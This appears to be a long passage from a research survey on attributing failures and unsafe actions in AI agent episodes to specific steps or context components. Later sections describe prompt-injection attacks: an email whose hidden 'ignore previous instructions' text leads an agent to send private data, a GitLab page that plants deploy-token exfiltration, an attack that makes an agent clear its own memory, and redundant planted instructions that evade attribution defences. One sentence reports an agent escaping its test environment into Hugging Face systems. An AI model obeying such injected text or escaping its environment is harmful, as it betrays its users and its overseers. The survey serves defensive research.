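| StepShield | Planted | Step of departure | kappa 0.82 |

Reviewers of a planted fault check for it at a known step, in an episode that is supposed to be clean up to that point. A natural failure often contains several mistakes, and people have to decide which of them mattered. The last row therefore does not show that people agree more about unsafe steps than about failed ones.

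In the original salary leak episode, one annotator could reasonably mark the export and another the choice of mailing list. But if a researcher took a safe episode, in which the agent sends the whole workbook to finance staff, and replaced the list with one that includes contractors, almost everyone would mark step 4, the step the researcher changed, even though the resulting episode is the same as the original.

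People seem to find planted faults fairly easily. Wang and colleagues had three evaluators search for the risky steps in HINTBench without seeing the answers. The evaluators scored 89.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed steps and false alarms, when answers up to three steps off counted as correct. The LongRCA students, who labelled natural failures, came within five steps of each other in only 50.3% of pairs. But the planting is only one possible reason for the difference, because HINTBench episodes average 24 steps and LongRCA episodes 156, and the HINTBench evaluators had trained alongside the annotators.

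Another reason is that Wang and colleagues had already removed the disputed episodes, keeping only candidates that all three annotators accepted. Suppose each annotator independently accepts a clear case 90% of the time and a borderline case 60% of the time. All three will then accept 73% of the clear cases but only 22% of the borderline ones. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the benchmark has fewer borderline cases. A monitor that scores well on it may therefore do worse on real episodes, which haven't been filtered this way.

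Filtering can also hide failures that no single step explains. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* identifies such episodes but leaves them out of its analysis of first mistakes. If a benchmark contains only episodes with one clear fault, a method loses no points for always naming a step.

### One right answer or several

Who&When and TraceElephant treated disagreement between annotators as noise. Annotators overlook evidence and apply guidelines unevenly, and discussion lets them correct each other. In both papers, the annotators reached agreement on every episode they labelled. A single label also keeps scoring simple and gives a developer one place to start.

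In and colleagues think several answers can be valid, because what counts as a mistake depends on what the reader considers a good way to do the task. In one of their examples, one analyst expects the agents to start with a web search and another accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps. MP-Bench keeps both answers and ranks steps by the share of experts who flagged them. The experts also wrote down why each step was wrong and what the agent should have done. In the salary leak, if all three experts flagged the choice of list and two flagged the export, the choice of list would rank above the export.

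In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a single label treat reasonable answers as wrong, and that this causes much of the poor performance of language models as judges.

Annotators disagree partly because they are usually asked which step, if corrected, would have saved the episode. Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators cannot really test this, because they would need to know the right replacement action and then rerun the episode from that point. Yeh and colleagues instead label every erroneous step that contributed to the failure and that the agent did not later correct. Their failed episodes have 1.56 such steps on average, and one has 12. Annotators still have to judge what "contributed" means, but they no longer have to choose one mistake when several combined.

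Experts can disagree without every answer being valid. One expert may be stricter than the others and flag many steps that they don't. The MP-Bench experts did not discuss their labels, so nobody knows how many of the steps flagged by only one expert would have stayed flagged after a discussion. Experts may also agree when the episode supports two answers, either because they are following a guideline to take the earliest step or because one colleague argues well.

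A benchmark that publishes one agreed label per episode can still test how much its results depend on that label, but only if it keeps the original labels too. Zhang and colleagues did this on the 294 LongRCA episodes with several labels. They scored six automatic methods 10,000 times, each time choosing one student's label at random for every episode. The same method had the highest exact-step accuracy every time, so the choice of label was unlikely to change which method came first, although it did change the scores.

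### Knowing how the episode ended

Annotators usually know that an episode failed before they start reading it. The LongRCA students saw the outcome check's verdict. *CodeTracer*'s annotators also had a correct solution and worked backwards from the failed test, asking at each stage which earlier decision had led to the problem. Working backwards makes sense for finding the decisive step but is riskier for finding the first unsafe step.

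Annotators who know how an episode ended risk hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. An annotator who knows that contractors received the salaries may decide that the agent should have been suspicious of a list called "Finance team". The same annotator might have passed over that step without knowing the outcome.

No study seems to have measured this bias by giving the same agent episodes to annotators who know the outcome and annotators who don't. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) comes closest. In it, one person with a software engineering background labelled 30 failed episodes and 10 successful decoys without knowing how any of them ended. The annotator avoided flagging the decoys, but put most labels at points where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or was not changing.

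This could mean that people who don't know the outcome notice trouble late. But the language models that labelled the same episodes showed a similar pattern, and no person who knew the outcome labelled them for comparison. The result shows that someone without hindsight can avoid blaming successful episodes, but not how hindsight would have changed the other labels.

Felicia and colleagues had three security engineers read 100 unsafe StepShield episodes one step at a time, without the answers, and flag the first suspicious step. In 92% of the episodes they flagged, their joint answer was the planted departure or one of the three steps after it. This suggests that people can recognise at least some unsafe steps without seeing the consequences. Every episode in the sample contained a violation, so the exercise doesn't measure how often the engineers would raise false alarms on safe ones.

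Projects can limit hindsight bias by hiding how an episode ended, mixing in successful episodes and allowing annotators to mark no step. Who&When contains only failures, and its guideline requires annotators to name a culprit even when no mistake is obvious. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, annotators also looked for mistakes in successful episodes and found some.

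## Asking a language model to read the transcript

A language model can read the record of an episode and name the step at fault much faster than a human annotator. In tests by Yeh and colleagues, GPT-5 took about 40 seconds per episode, and a plain reading with the same model cost Barke and colleagues about $0.05. Researchers score the model's answers against human labels, so a score of 50% means the model chose the same step as the annotators half the time. Annotators often disagree with each other about the step. The scores below come from failed tasks, except those from HINTBench.

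### Three ways to read an episode

Zhang and colleagues, who built Who&When, tested three procedures in 2025, and later work still uses them for comparison:

- **All at once.** The judge receives the task and the complete log, and names the agent and the step in one answer.
- **Step by step.** The judge receives the log one step at a time and decides whether the newest step contains a mistake. It stops at the first one it finds.
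- **Halving.** The judge sees the whole log and decides which half contains the mistake. It then sees only that half and chooses again, until one step remains. A log of 128 steps takes seven rounds.

Each procedure can fail differently on the salary leak. A judge that reads step by step sees the export at step 3 before it knows who will receive the file, and a strict one may stop even earlier, when the agent opens a workbook with salaries in it. A judge that halves the log has to choose between steps 1–3 and steps 4–6, although the leak needed one action from each half, and it cannot revisit that choice. A judge that reads everything at once has all the evidence but must still pick out one line of a long text.

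The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the step. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but with different procedures. The table averages results from the benchmark's two parts and covers runs with and without the task's correct answer. One part has short logs from automatically generated teams of agents, and the other has longer logs from a hand-built system.

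| Procedure | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Zhang and colleagues think that a judge needs the whole conversation to compare the agents, but that models struggle to find one specific item in a long text. Their results with looser scoring fit this explanation. On the hand-built system's logs, a judge that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the labeled step in 43.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for one that read step by step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the exact-step accuracy of all three procedures fell to nearly zero.

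Combining two procedures, the judge first named an agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps. It found the right step in 12.3% of the hand-built system's failures, up from 7.9%, but used about 149,000 tokens per episode instead of 88,000. The judges were more useful in aggregate. All three procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, so a developer would know where to start even if many individual labels were wrong.

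### What newer models changed

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) reran the three procedures on all of Who&When with three recent models. Halving now found the exact step in 31.5% to 37.5% of episodes, and reading all at once found it in 14.7% to 17.9%. The share for reading all at once rose to about 46% when an answer one step off counted as correct, so the judge often named a step next to the right one.

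These scores depend heavily on details of the set-up, so a difference of a few points between papers means little. Qi and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the same 184 episodes whole, but with their own prompt. Their figures imply that it found the exact step 34.8% of the time, more than twice the 14.7% that Deng and colleagues report for the same model.

The strongest models do better with plain prompting. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra on the generated teams and 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the hand-built system. The 39.3% seems to be based on only 28 episodes, so each episode accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

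Deng and colleagues' own method, DeFA, identified the step with 52.7% accuracy and the agent with 72.3% accuracy on the full benchmark. The next table lists these results alongside those from other benchmarks of failed tasks.

| Benchmark | Average steps | Plain reading, exact step | Best specialised method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (planted faults) | 7.5 | 64.3–71.7% | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |
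| Who&When | about 22 | 14.7–37.5% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 29 | 41.5–52.5% | 52.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 120 | 7.0–17.4% | 24.4% | Qi and colleagues |

Who&When Pro is easier partly because it uses short episodes with planted errors. The programming tasks are the hardest, and the best result on them is 21 correct answers out of 86. The model behind that result got 15 right with plain prompting.

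### Following an error through the episode

Because later steps inherit earlier mistakes, several methods have the judge map which steps used which earlier results before it names a culprit.

DeFA analyzes the transcript in stages. It links each tool request to its result and each delegated job to the work that followed. A language model then adds links wherever a later step uses an earlier fact or conclusion. For long episodes, DeFA gives the model one segment in full and summaries of the others. The model lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and finally chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the task succeed.

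In one Who&When episode, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. The relevant chain is 12 → 16 → 19:

1. At step 12, the web-browsing agent retrieves a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it.
2. At step 16, another agent compares the lists but includes *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and leaves out *Demon Slayer*.
3. At step 19, the system outputs five shared films. The correct answer is six.

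The wrong number first appears as an answer at step 19, but that step only repeats the result of the comparison at step 16. The table used in the comparison was correct, so the error entered at step 16, which is also the step the annotators labeled. If the table had been missing *Demon Slayer*, the same reasoning would have traced the error to step 12.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first drafts an expectation of what the agents should have done, based on the task, the available tools and the wrong final answer, without looking at the steps in between. This keeps the judge from adopting the agents' own mistaken reasoning. FALAT then labels how the suspicious steps relate to each other. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error, and some steps lead nowhere. FALAT uses these labels to discard errors that never reached the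 final answer.

FALAT prompts the model to judge whether fixing each of up to three remaining candidate steps would lead to the right outcome. It found the exact step in 46.0% of failures by the generated teams and 29.1% of those by the hand-built system. CHIEF, an earlier graph-based method, found it in 37.3% and 17.0% with the same models.

Qi and colleagues' TrajDebug focuses on whether an error still mattered at the end of the episode. The judge must quote both the mistaken claim and the evidence it contradicts, which discourages invented errors. The judge then checks whether the agent repaired the mistake and whether the mistake had a lasting effect. Without that check, accuracy on the programming tasks fell from 24.4% to 16.3%, slightly below plain prompting. This makes sense because most mistakes in a long episode turn out to be harmless.

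### Checking steps against rules

Barke and colleagues give the judge a list of broken rules along with the transcript. Their system, AgentRx, generates the rules from the tool descriptions, any written company policy and the episode so far. Each rule has a test and a condition that determines when the rule applies. In one episode, a shop assistant tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx generates a rule that the number must match the tool's response, then counts the options to check it. It runs tests in code where it can and uses a language model for the rest. The judge may still overrule a reported violation.

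On customer-service failures, adding the violations raised exact-step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%. On failures by the hand-built system from Who&When, accuracy rose only from 32.6% to at most 36.4%. Generating the rules once for the whole episode raised the cost from $0.05 to $0.18.

A violation can also point to the wrong step. In one episode, the agent in charge wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that. AgentRx instead focused on step 51, near the end, where a content filter blocked the system. That block was a consequence of the earlier mistake.

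Other teams have had mixed results with the method. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, Qi and colleagues measured 36.3% for AgentRx and 42.8% for plain prompting on customer-service tasks. Deng and colleagues found that AgentRx beat all three basic procedures on Who&When, but on Who&When Pro it did so with only one of three models. Rules may suit safety work better, because an organisation often has them already. A ban on sending salary data to outsiders would flag step 5 of the leak without needing to guess what the agent should have done.

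### Searching again

When a log is very long, a judge may also settle on the first plausible explanation before it has read the relevant evidence. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, let judges open parts of the record as needed. After each judge's first answer, they prompted it three more times to challenge its conclusion and look at evidence it had not yet read. For comparison, they asked the same judges only to reconsider.

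The test used 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. The judge had to classify the root cause but not give a step number. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with the search prompts, but only to 0.479 when it was asked to reconsider. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either instruction.

The method also helped judges locate errors in long research episodes, though they still missed most of them. Opus 4.8 went from 3 correct answers out of 33 to 5, and GPT-5.5 from 6 to 8. On short episodes, extra rounds often made the judge abandon a correct answer, because it had already seen most of the evidence and the prompts only pressured it to change its answer.

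### Detectors trained on successful episodes

Yeh and colleagues' detector, OAT, learns what successful episodes look like and flags steps that depart from the pattern, without asking a language model for a verdict. A language model turns each step into a list of numbers, h, that represents its content. A small network learns how these numbers change over the course of a successful episode and produces a reconstruction, ĥ, of each step. The suspicion score for step t is the squared distance between the two, ‖h<sub>t</sub> − ĥ<sub>t</sub>‖².

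For training, Yeh and colleagues collected 103 successful episodes and labelled no failed ones. On new failures from the same set of tasks, their method, OAT, reached an F1 of 0.435, against 0.181 for GPT-5. This comparison makes OAT look better than it should, because GPT-5 did worse than picking one step at random, which scored 0.255. Two standard outlier detectors that ignore the order of steps scored 0.411, so most of OAT's gain over GPT-5 did not depend on modelling that order.

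On Who&When, the three steps OAT ranked most suspicious included the labelled step in 45.1% of episodes, compared with about 41% for three steps chosen at random. OAT's full ranking was clearly better than chance, but a developer who checked only the top few steps would gain little.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* tests OAT with a smaller model, and OAT finds the exact step in 16.7% of the generated teams' failures and 10.1% of the hand-built system's. The paper's own method, SOAP, finds it in 47.6% and 34.5%. SOAP learns from failed episodes instead and passes suspicion scores from later steps back to the earlier steps they drew on. It needs no step labels to build its reference data, but the researchers used labels on a fifth of the episodes to choose its settings.

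OAT is attractive because it is fast. Scoring an episode takes a few milliseconds, or about a second if the numbers for each step have to be computed first. The choice of training episodes matters a great deal for safety. The salary leak counts as a completed task, so a detector trained on every completed task could learn to treat such leaks as normal.

### What the judge needs to see

Chen and colleagues used TraceElephant to measure how much less accurate a judge is when the log leaves out what the agents received, as in Who&When. With the complete trace, which it could search with tools, their judge named the right agent in 66% of failures and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing the inputs alone cut step accuracy to 19%.

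In the salary leak, a log of outputs would show which mailing list the agent chose, but it might not show whether the agent had seen that the list included contractors. Without that information, a reader could still work out how the salaries got out, but not whether the choice was careless.

Complete traces also changed which procedure worked best. When the judge had the task's correct answer, reading all at once found the exact step in 28.1% of TraceElephant failures, compared with 16.7% for reading step by step and 12.9% for halving. This may be partly because TraceElephant sometimes attributes the failure to a later agent that should have caught an error, in which case a judge that stops at the first mistake misses the labeled step.

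### Finding risky steps

Wang and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models on the 536 artificial episodes in HINTBench. The models first had to classify each episode as safe or unsafe. Their score was the average of the F1 for safe episodes and the F1 for unsafe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34. A judge that called every episode unsafe would score about 43, because its F1 would be about 85 for unsafe episodes and 0 for safe ones.

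The models also had to list the risky steps and assign each to one of twelve types, such as skipping a required confirmation. A listed step counts as correctly located if it falls within three steps of a labelled risky step. The stricter score also requires the right type.

| | Safe or unsafe | Location only | Location and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 91.04 | 89.63 | 73.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.34 | 58.18 | 36.07 |
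| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.14 | 58.04 | 36.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.37 | 52.33 | 33.58 |

The drop from 80.34 to 36.07 therefore combines errors in finding the risky place with errors in naming what was wrong there. Sonnet 4.6 was considerably better at the first task, but it was still about 31 points behind people on location alone. The scoring is also generous, since the tolerance covers up to seven steps in episodes that average 24. If the label for the salary leak were step 3, any of that episode's six steps would count as correct.

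Letting the models reason more made little difference. GPT-5.5's score for detecting unsafe episodes fell from 72.95 to 68.77, and its score for locating the unsafe step fell from 54.17 to 53.13. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Judges also seem to rely on what happens after a risky action. When Wang and colleagues cut unsafe episodes off immediately after the first risky action and mixed them with unfinished safe episodes, the best detection score was 64.43. Most models tended to call these fragments safe. Even on complete episodes, the best specialised guard model scored only 53.18, and none of the guard models had a standard output format that could report which step was risky.

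### Inside the judging model

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models that name the wrong step still contain the information needed to name the right one. They recorded the internal activity of seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for each step of an episode. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recognise the labelled step from that activity.

The probes did much better than the models' answers. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the exact step in 47.6% of failures by the generated teams, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

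That name may be an overstatement. The probes were trained on labelled examples and the prompted models were not, so a probe could have learned patterns specific to the benchmark, such as where its labels usually fall. A second experiment gives better evidence that the model's own processing contains useful information. Zheng and colleagues looked for attention heads that tended to focus on the labelled step. Attention heads are small components that control which parts of the text a model draws on. They then pushed the model's answer towards the step those heads focused on most. This technique, called grafting, was more accurate than the best prompting method at finding the exact step, for every model and on both parts of Who&When. For Qwen 7B on the generated teams, accuracy rose to 30.2%.

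Grafting requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples for choosing the heads. Plain prompting of the strongest commercial models beat every probe in the study. It is unknown whether those models have a similar gap, because Zheng and colleagues had no access to the models' internals.

### What reading cannot settle

The main objection to all these methods is that a transcript records what happened together but not what caused what. Any conclusion from DeFA or FALAT that correcting a step would have saved the task is an untested prediction.

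How much a judge can learn from the transcript alone depends on which step the label is meant to identify. Anyone who can see the recipients can work out that a different mailing list would have kept the salaries inside the company. But suppose one agent picks the list with contractors half the time and another always picks it. Both can produce exactly the same transcript, so a judge can't tell them apart by reading it. Yet the point of commitment is step 4 for the first agent and step 3 for the second, because the second is certain to leak the salaries once it has exported them.

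Benchmark scores do not reveal this weakness, because the labels are also judgements, made by people, about what a correction would have done. A judge that agreed with the annotators on every label, including the mistaken ones, would get a perfect score.

Reading the transcript is often the only option. Yeh and colleagues point out that re-running an episode takes extra computation and requires an environment that can be restored at any step, which most settings lack. Raj and colleagues cite an intrusion in which an agent driven by OpenAI models escaped its test environment and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators pieced together what had happened from more than 70,000 messages and files, and repeated readings turned up evidence missed in earlier ones.

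When the system can be re-run, a judge can narrow down which steps to re-run it from. Chen and colleagues had a judge propose candidate steps, then re-ran the system only from those. Exact-step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the correct step was found in about seven more of the 220 failures. The true benefit may be larger, because a re-run that uncovered a cause the annotators had missed would have been counted as an error.

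## Tracing a harmful action back through what the agent had read and done

Attribution methods start from the harmful action and measure how much each earlier part of the agent's context contributed to it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and so to any complete action. Researchers can therefore alter the context and calculate how likely the model would then have been to write the same action, without running any tools or continuing the episode.

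A harmful action can be traced to components such as the user's request, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, and the agent's own reasoning. The cause can therefore be something the agent read rather than something it did. Much of this work concerns indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read.

### Removing components and adding them

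Leave-one-out attribution removes one component and keeps everything else. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use it to defend agents against injected instructions. The score of component X for action Y in context C is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

A positive score means the component made the action more likely. Kim and colleagues divide the score by the number of tokens in the action so they can compare long actions with short ones.

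Incremental attribution reveals the components in their original order and records what each one adds. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, define the gain from component i as

g(i) = log P(Y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log P(Y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the office agent reads a handbook page and then last quarter's email before it picks the mailing list with contractors. With neither document the probability of that choice is 10%, and with both it is 80%. The total change is ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08. How the two methods distribute it depends on what the agent would do with only one of the documents:

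| | Leave-one-out: handbook | Leave-one-out: email | Incremental: handbook | Incremental: email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the handbook matters | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Either document is enough | 0 | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |
| The agent needs both | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |

If either document alone is enough to cause the harmful action, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other in the context. Incremental attribution gives all the credit to the document the agent read first. If the action requires both documents, incremental attribution credits only the second.

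Qian and colleagues add a second stage that ranks the sentences inside the highest-scoring components. It combines two measures. "Drop" is the leave-one-out score of the sentence, and "Hold" compares the action's probability given that sentence alone with its probability given the whole context. The sum simplifies to

log P(Y | sentence alone) − log P(Y | context without the sentence)

Hold helps when two sentences repeat each other, since each still predicts the action on its own. It can't help if the repeated instruction is in a later document, because that document adds little in the first stage and the second stage may never examine it.

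Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight episodes they built with Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a personal assistant reads an email containing an injected instruction and sends private address data to an outsider. The method picked out the email and then the sentence that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. In another, a financial adviser that should encourage frugality recommends a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. Neither episode contains an error message or a failed task for a debugging tool to find.

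The top-ranked sentence matched the human labels in 15 of 16 cases (93.75%), against 13 of 16 (81.25%) for leave-one-out alone. The labels were the easy ones, because Qian and colleagues kept only sentences that all five annotators had marked.

### Direct and distant causes

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a larger benchmark of 1,351 episodes. It comes from a team at Huawei, separate from the one that built TraceElephant. The action to explain is unsafe in 532 episodes, advances the user's task in 409, and is a refusal in 410. The episodes come from AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the data that office agents read, and from two parts of another security benchmark, Agent3Sigma.

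Each episode has one primary cause, the component labeled as the root of the action. An unsafe episode may also have an attack chain, which carries the attacker's influence forward, and an execution chain, the steps the agent takes to carry out the harm. The primary cause does not have to come first. In one example, an attacker builds up a pretext over several messages and then makes the request that leads the agent to stored credentials. The request is the primary cause, and the earlier messages form the attack chain. About 24% of the unsafe episodes have an attack chain and 40% an execution chain, usually of only one or two components.

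A language model drafted the labels. Chen, Sun and colleagues list human review among their contributions, but the validation they describe consists of automatic format checks followed by a second language-model reviewer. They acknowledge that some episodes have other plausible explanations.

The next table shows how often each method ranked the labelled primary cause first. A cause is direct if it comes immediately before the action and long-range if anything separates the two.

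| Action to explain | Direct: incremental | Direct: leave-one-out | Long-range: incremental | Long-range: leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 41.3% | 85.2% | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Step in the user's task | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Refusal | 18.0% | 94.6% | 12.7% | 44.6% |

The two perfect scores mean little because those episodes contain almost no components to choose from besides the system prompt and the user's request. Across all unsafe actions, leave-one-out was right 54.1% of the time and incremental attribution 34.1%. Always naming the component just before the action would have been right 35.6% of the time, so incremental attribution did no better than a rule that ignores the content. Leave-one-out did better, but most of its correct answers were direct causes.

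Leave-one-out probably misses distant causes because agents repeat what they read. Once an agent has written "I will now send the records to this address", deleting the email containing that instruction changes little. The same happens with ordinary tasks, where the cause is typically the user's request. By the final action, the agent's earlier steps make the task obvious without the request, which would explain the 12.0%.

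The results for chains fit this explanation. Leave-one-out finds the late steps that carry out the harm much more easily than the early ones that set it up. Averaged over the three sources, it placed 77% of an execution chain among its three highest-ranked components, but only 23% of an attack chain. Kim and colleagues saw the effect of repetition directly. When their defence cleaned the injected passage but left the agent's later reasoning, 1.75% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.29% when it also removed that reasoning.

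### Asking about one part of an action

An email call contains several decisions, including whom to write to, what to attach and whether to send anything. A leave-one-out score covers the whole text of the call, so a document can score highly just because it supplied the subject line. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) therefore start with a question about one aspect of the action. For the salary leak, "Where did the recipient list come from?" and "Which policy governed this email?" should lead to different parts of the record.

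Their method compares the observed action with a contrast action that leaves out the decision in question. For the first question, the contrast would be to proceed without committing to that recipient list. The ranking then takes four steps:

1. A small open model reads the history and chooses between the two actions, labelled A and B. The method repeats this with the labels swapped and averages the model's preference for the observed action into a number, J.
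2. It calculates how sensitive J is to each token i in the history. If eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, the sensitivity aᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of J with respect to eᵢ.
3. It gives more weight to tokens that resemble the question: wᵢ = aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ/τ), where Rᵢ measures the resemblance and τ controls how much it counts.
4. It adds up the weights in each part of the history, divides by the square root of the number of tokens there, and ranks the parts.

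This takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. Leave-one-out needed about 41 forward passes for the same history.

The complete system runs three small models and accepts their first choice if they agree. Otherwise another language model picks from their leading candidates. Liu and colleagues compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the history and answered the question directly. The test used 1,041 of the 1,396 questions in their benchmark, A³Bench. The table shows how often each found the labelled source.

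| Question | Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a parameter come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The unsafe actions all come from AgentDojo, where the injected instructions seem easy to spot. The method does worst on parameters, although tracing them is one of its main purposes. In 73.3% of its parameter errors, it selected a later mention of the value. In one episode, a shop's agent found the ZIP code 77242 in an order history at step 12 and used it again at step 17, and the method selected step 17. The scoring does not distinguish a value's first appearance from a repetition.

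The question affects the ranking. When Liu and colleagues kept the episode and the action fixed but asked about a different aspect, the original source fell in the ranking and the source for the new question rose. Some questions have more than one reasonable answer. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the labels because another source was plausible, then settled on one source by discussion.

It is less clear whether the scores reflect the real agent's behaviour. Outsiders cannot calculate the probability of a fixed action for most commercial models, so researchers score it with a smaller, open model. Kim and colleagues used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in place of Gemini, and acknowledge in their conference slides that they could not check its scores against those of the real agent. Instead, they showed that the defence cut successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7% in a shopping test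 with an attacker who adapts to the conversation.

In part of Liu and colleagues' data, the agent was an open model, so they could compare stand-in models with the agent's own. Some stand-ins located the labelled sources better than the agent's own model did, even though they often would have taken a different action. This is convenient for an auditor, but it also suggests that the ranking reflects what any capable reader could see in the record as much as what influenced this agent. Liu and colleagues describe their traces as the visible basis for an action, not as a causal account of the model's internal computation.

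### Tracing links through a graph

Another approach is to connect the steps in a graph and work out what would remain if one of them were missing. Judges build such graphs too, but CausalTrace uses the graph to answer this counterfactual question explicitly. In *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The page contains a hidden instruction to create a deploy token, a credential for the project, and send it to an attacker. The agent reads the issue, sees the instruction, goes to the settings, opens the token page, creates the token, builds a web request and sends it.

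CausalTrace connects such steps with three kinds of link:

- **Data:** one step uses information from another, as when the token goes into the web request.
- **Trust:** outside content acquires the standing of an instruction, as when the agent adopts the hidden text as a goal.
- **State:** one step makes another possible, as when opening the token page allows the agent to create a token.

It then calculates whether the harm would still have occurred if the injected instruction had been blocked. In the GitLab case, no other route leads from the user's request for a reaction to sending a token, so the harm depends on the injection. If the user had asked the agent to send a token to that address, a legitimate route would remain. CausalTrace searches the graph in both directions to recover the attack chain.

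The evaluation data combine crowdsourced records, existing agent benchmarks, and semi-real and real scenarios. Mothukuri and Parizi also built CausalBench, a set of semi-real episodes with labelled causal links. In their abstract, they report strong detection, better than that of methods that scan for suspicious content, and high recall of the links in attack chains. The abstract gives no figures for these results, so they can't be compared with those of leave-one-out.

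Nobody blocks the instruction and reruns the agent to check the counterfactual answer, so the answer is only as accurate as the graph. Missing links are a particular danger. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a web page leads an agent to register an attacker's access key and later clear its own working memory. Clearing the memory takes no parameters and shares no data with registering the key, so a graph with only data links would not connect the two. An investigator who started from the cleared memory might never find the key.

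AgentTracer fills such gaps by reading the agent's recorded reasoning to see what prompted each call and comparing the call with what the user's request authorised. In logs that mixed attacks with 1,800 ordinary requests, it located the injection's entry point in 94.17% of cases. But an agent's written reasoning may omit what actually prompted a call. AgentTracer also looks back only as far as the latest user request, so it would miss an instruction the agent had saved to memory during an earlier task.

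### Influence, permission and harm

A component can strongly influence an action without anything being wrong. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 matched cases in *Influence Is Not Authority*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. In one version the user supplies Alice's account number, and in the other the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The transfer is identical and authorised both times.

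Ahad and colleagues rebuilt the CausalArmor score from its published description. Moving the value from the user to the tool was harmless, but it made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. They then changed the recipient to Mallory, whom the user had not authorised. This also raised suspicion, but by less on average than the move had. A threshold that avoided every false alarm in the test missed most of the unauthorised actions. The score therefore helps detect attacks, but someone still has to check the action against what the user allowed.

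The same problem affects the salary leak. The employee's request strongly influenced the email, because the agent would have had no reason to write one without it, but the employee did nothing wrong. The email caused harm because the list included contractors. If that fact never appeared in the agent's context, attribution can't score it, just as it can't score a missing warning. Attribution can show that a handbook page led the agent to the list, but an investigator has to look outside the record to learn why using the list was harmful.

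A leave-one-out score is incomplete even as an account of why the agent acted. It keeps every later step unchanged, so it misses any influence the handbook page had through the agent's later choices.

Redundant instructions are the hardest case. If an attacker plants the same instruction in two documents, removing either one alone does not prevent the harm, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that neither caused it. The same problem arises if the investigator uses a graph and blocks one instruction at a time, because the other still leads to the harm. Kim and colleagues recognise that an attacker could exploit this by spreading influence over many passages, but they argue that this would be difficult in ordinary language, where the decisive instruction tends to be concentrated in one place. Their defence remained effective against the multi-turn attacks they tried.

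Removing components in groups would expose simple duplicates, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An episode with 20 components has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testing every pair would still miss an instruction that the attacker planted three times.

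## Re-running the episode from a chosen step

Researchers can test what a transcript leaves open by going back to a step, changing it and letting the agent carry on. A fresh continuation of this kind is called a rollout. The test works as follows:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's context to their state just before the chosen step.
2. Change the step, or let the agent decide it again.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, choosing all its later actions itself.
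4. Apply the outcome check.
5. Repeat this many times, because the agent can act differently each time, and count how often harm follows.
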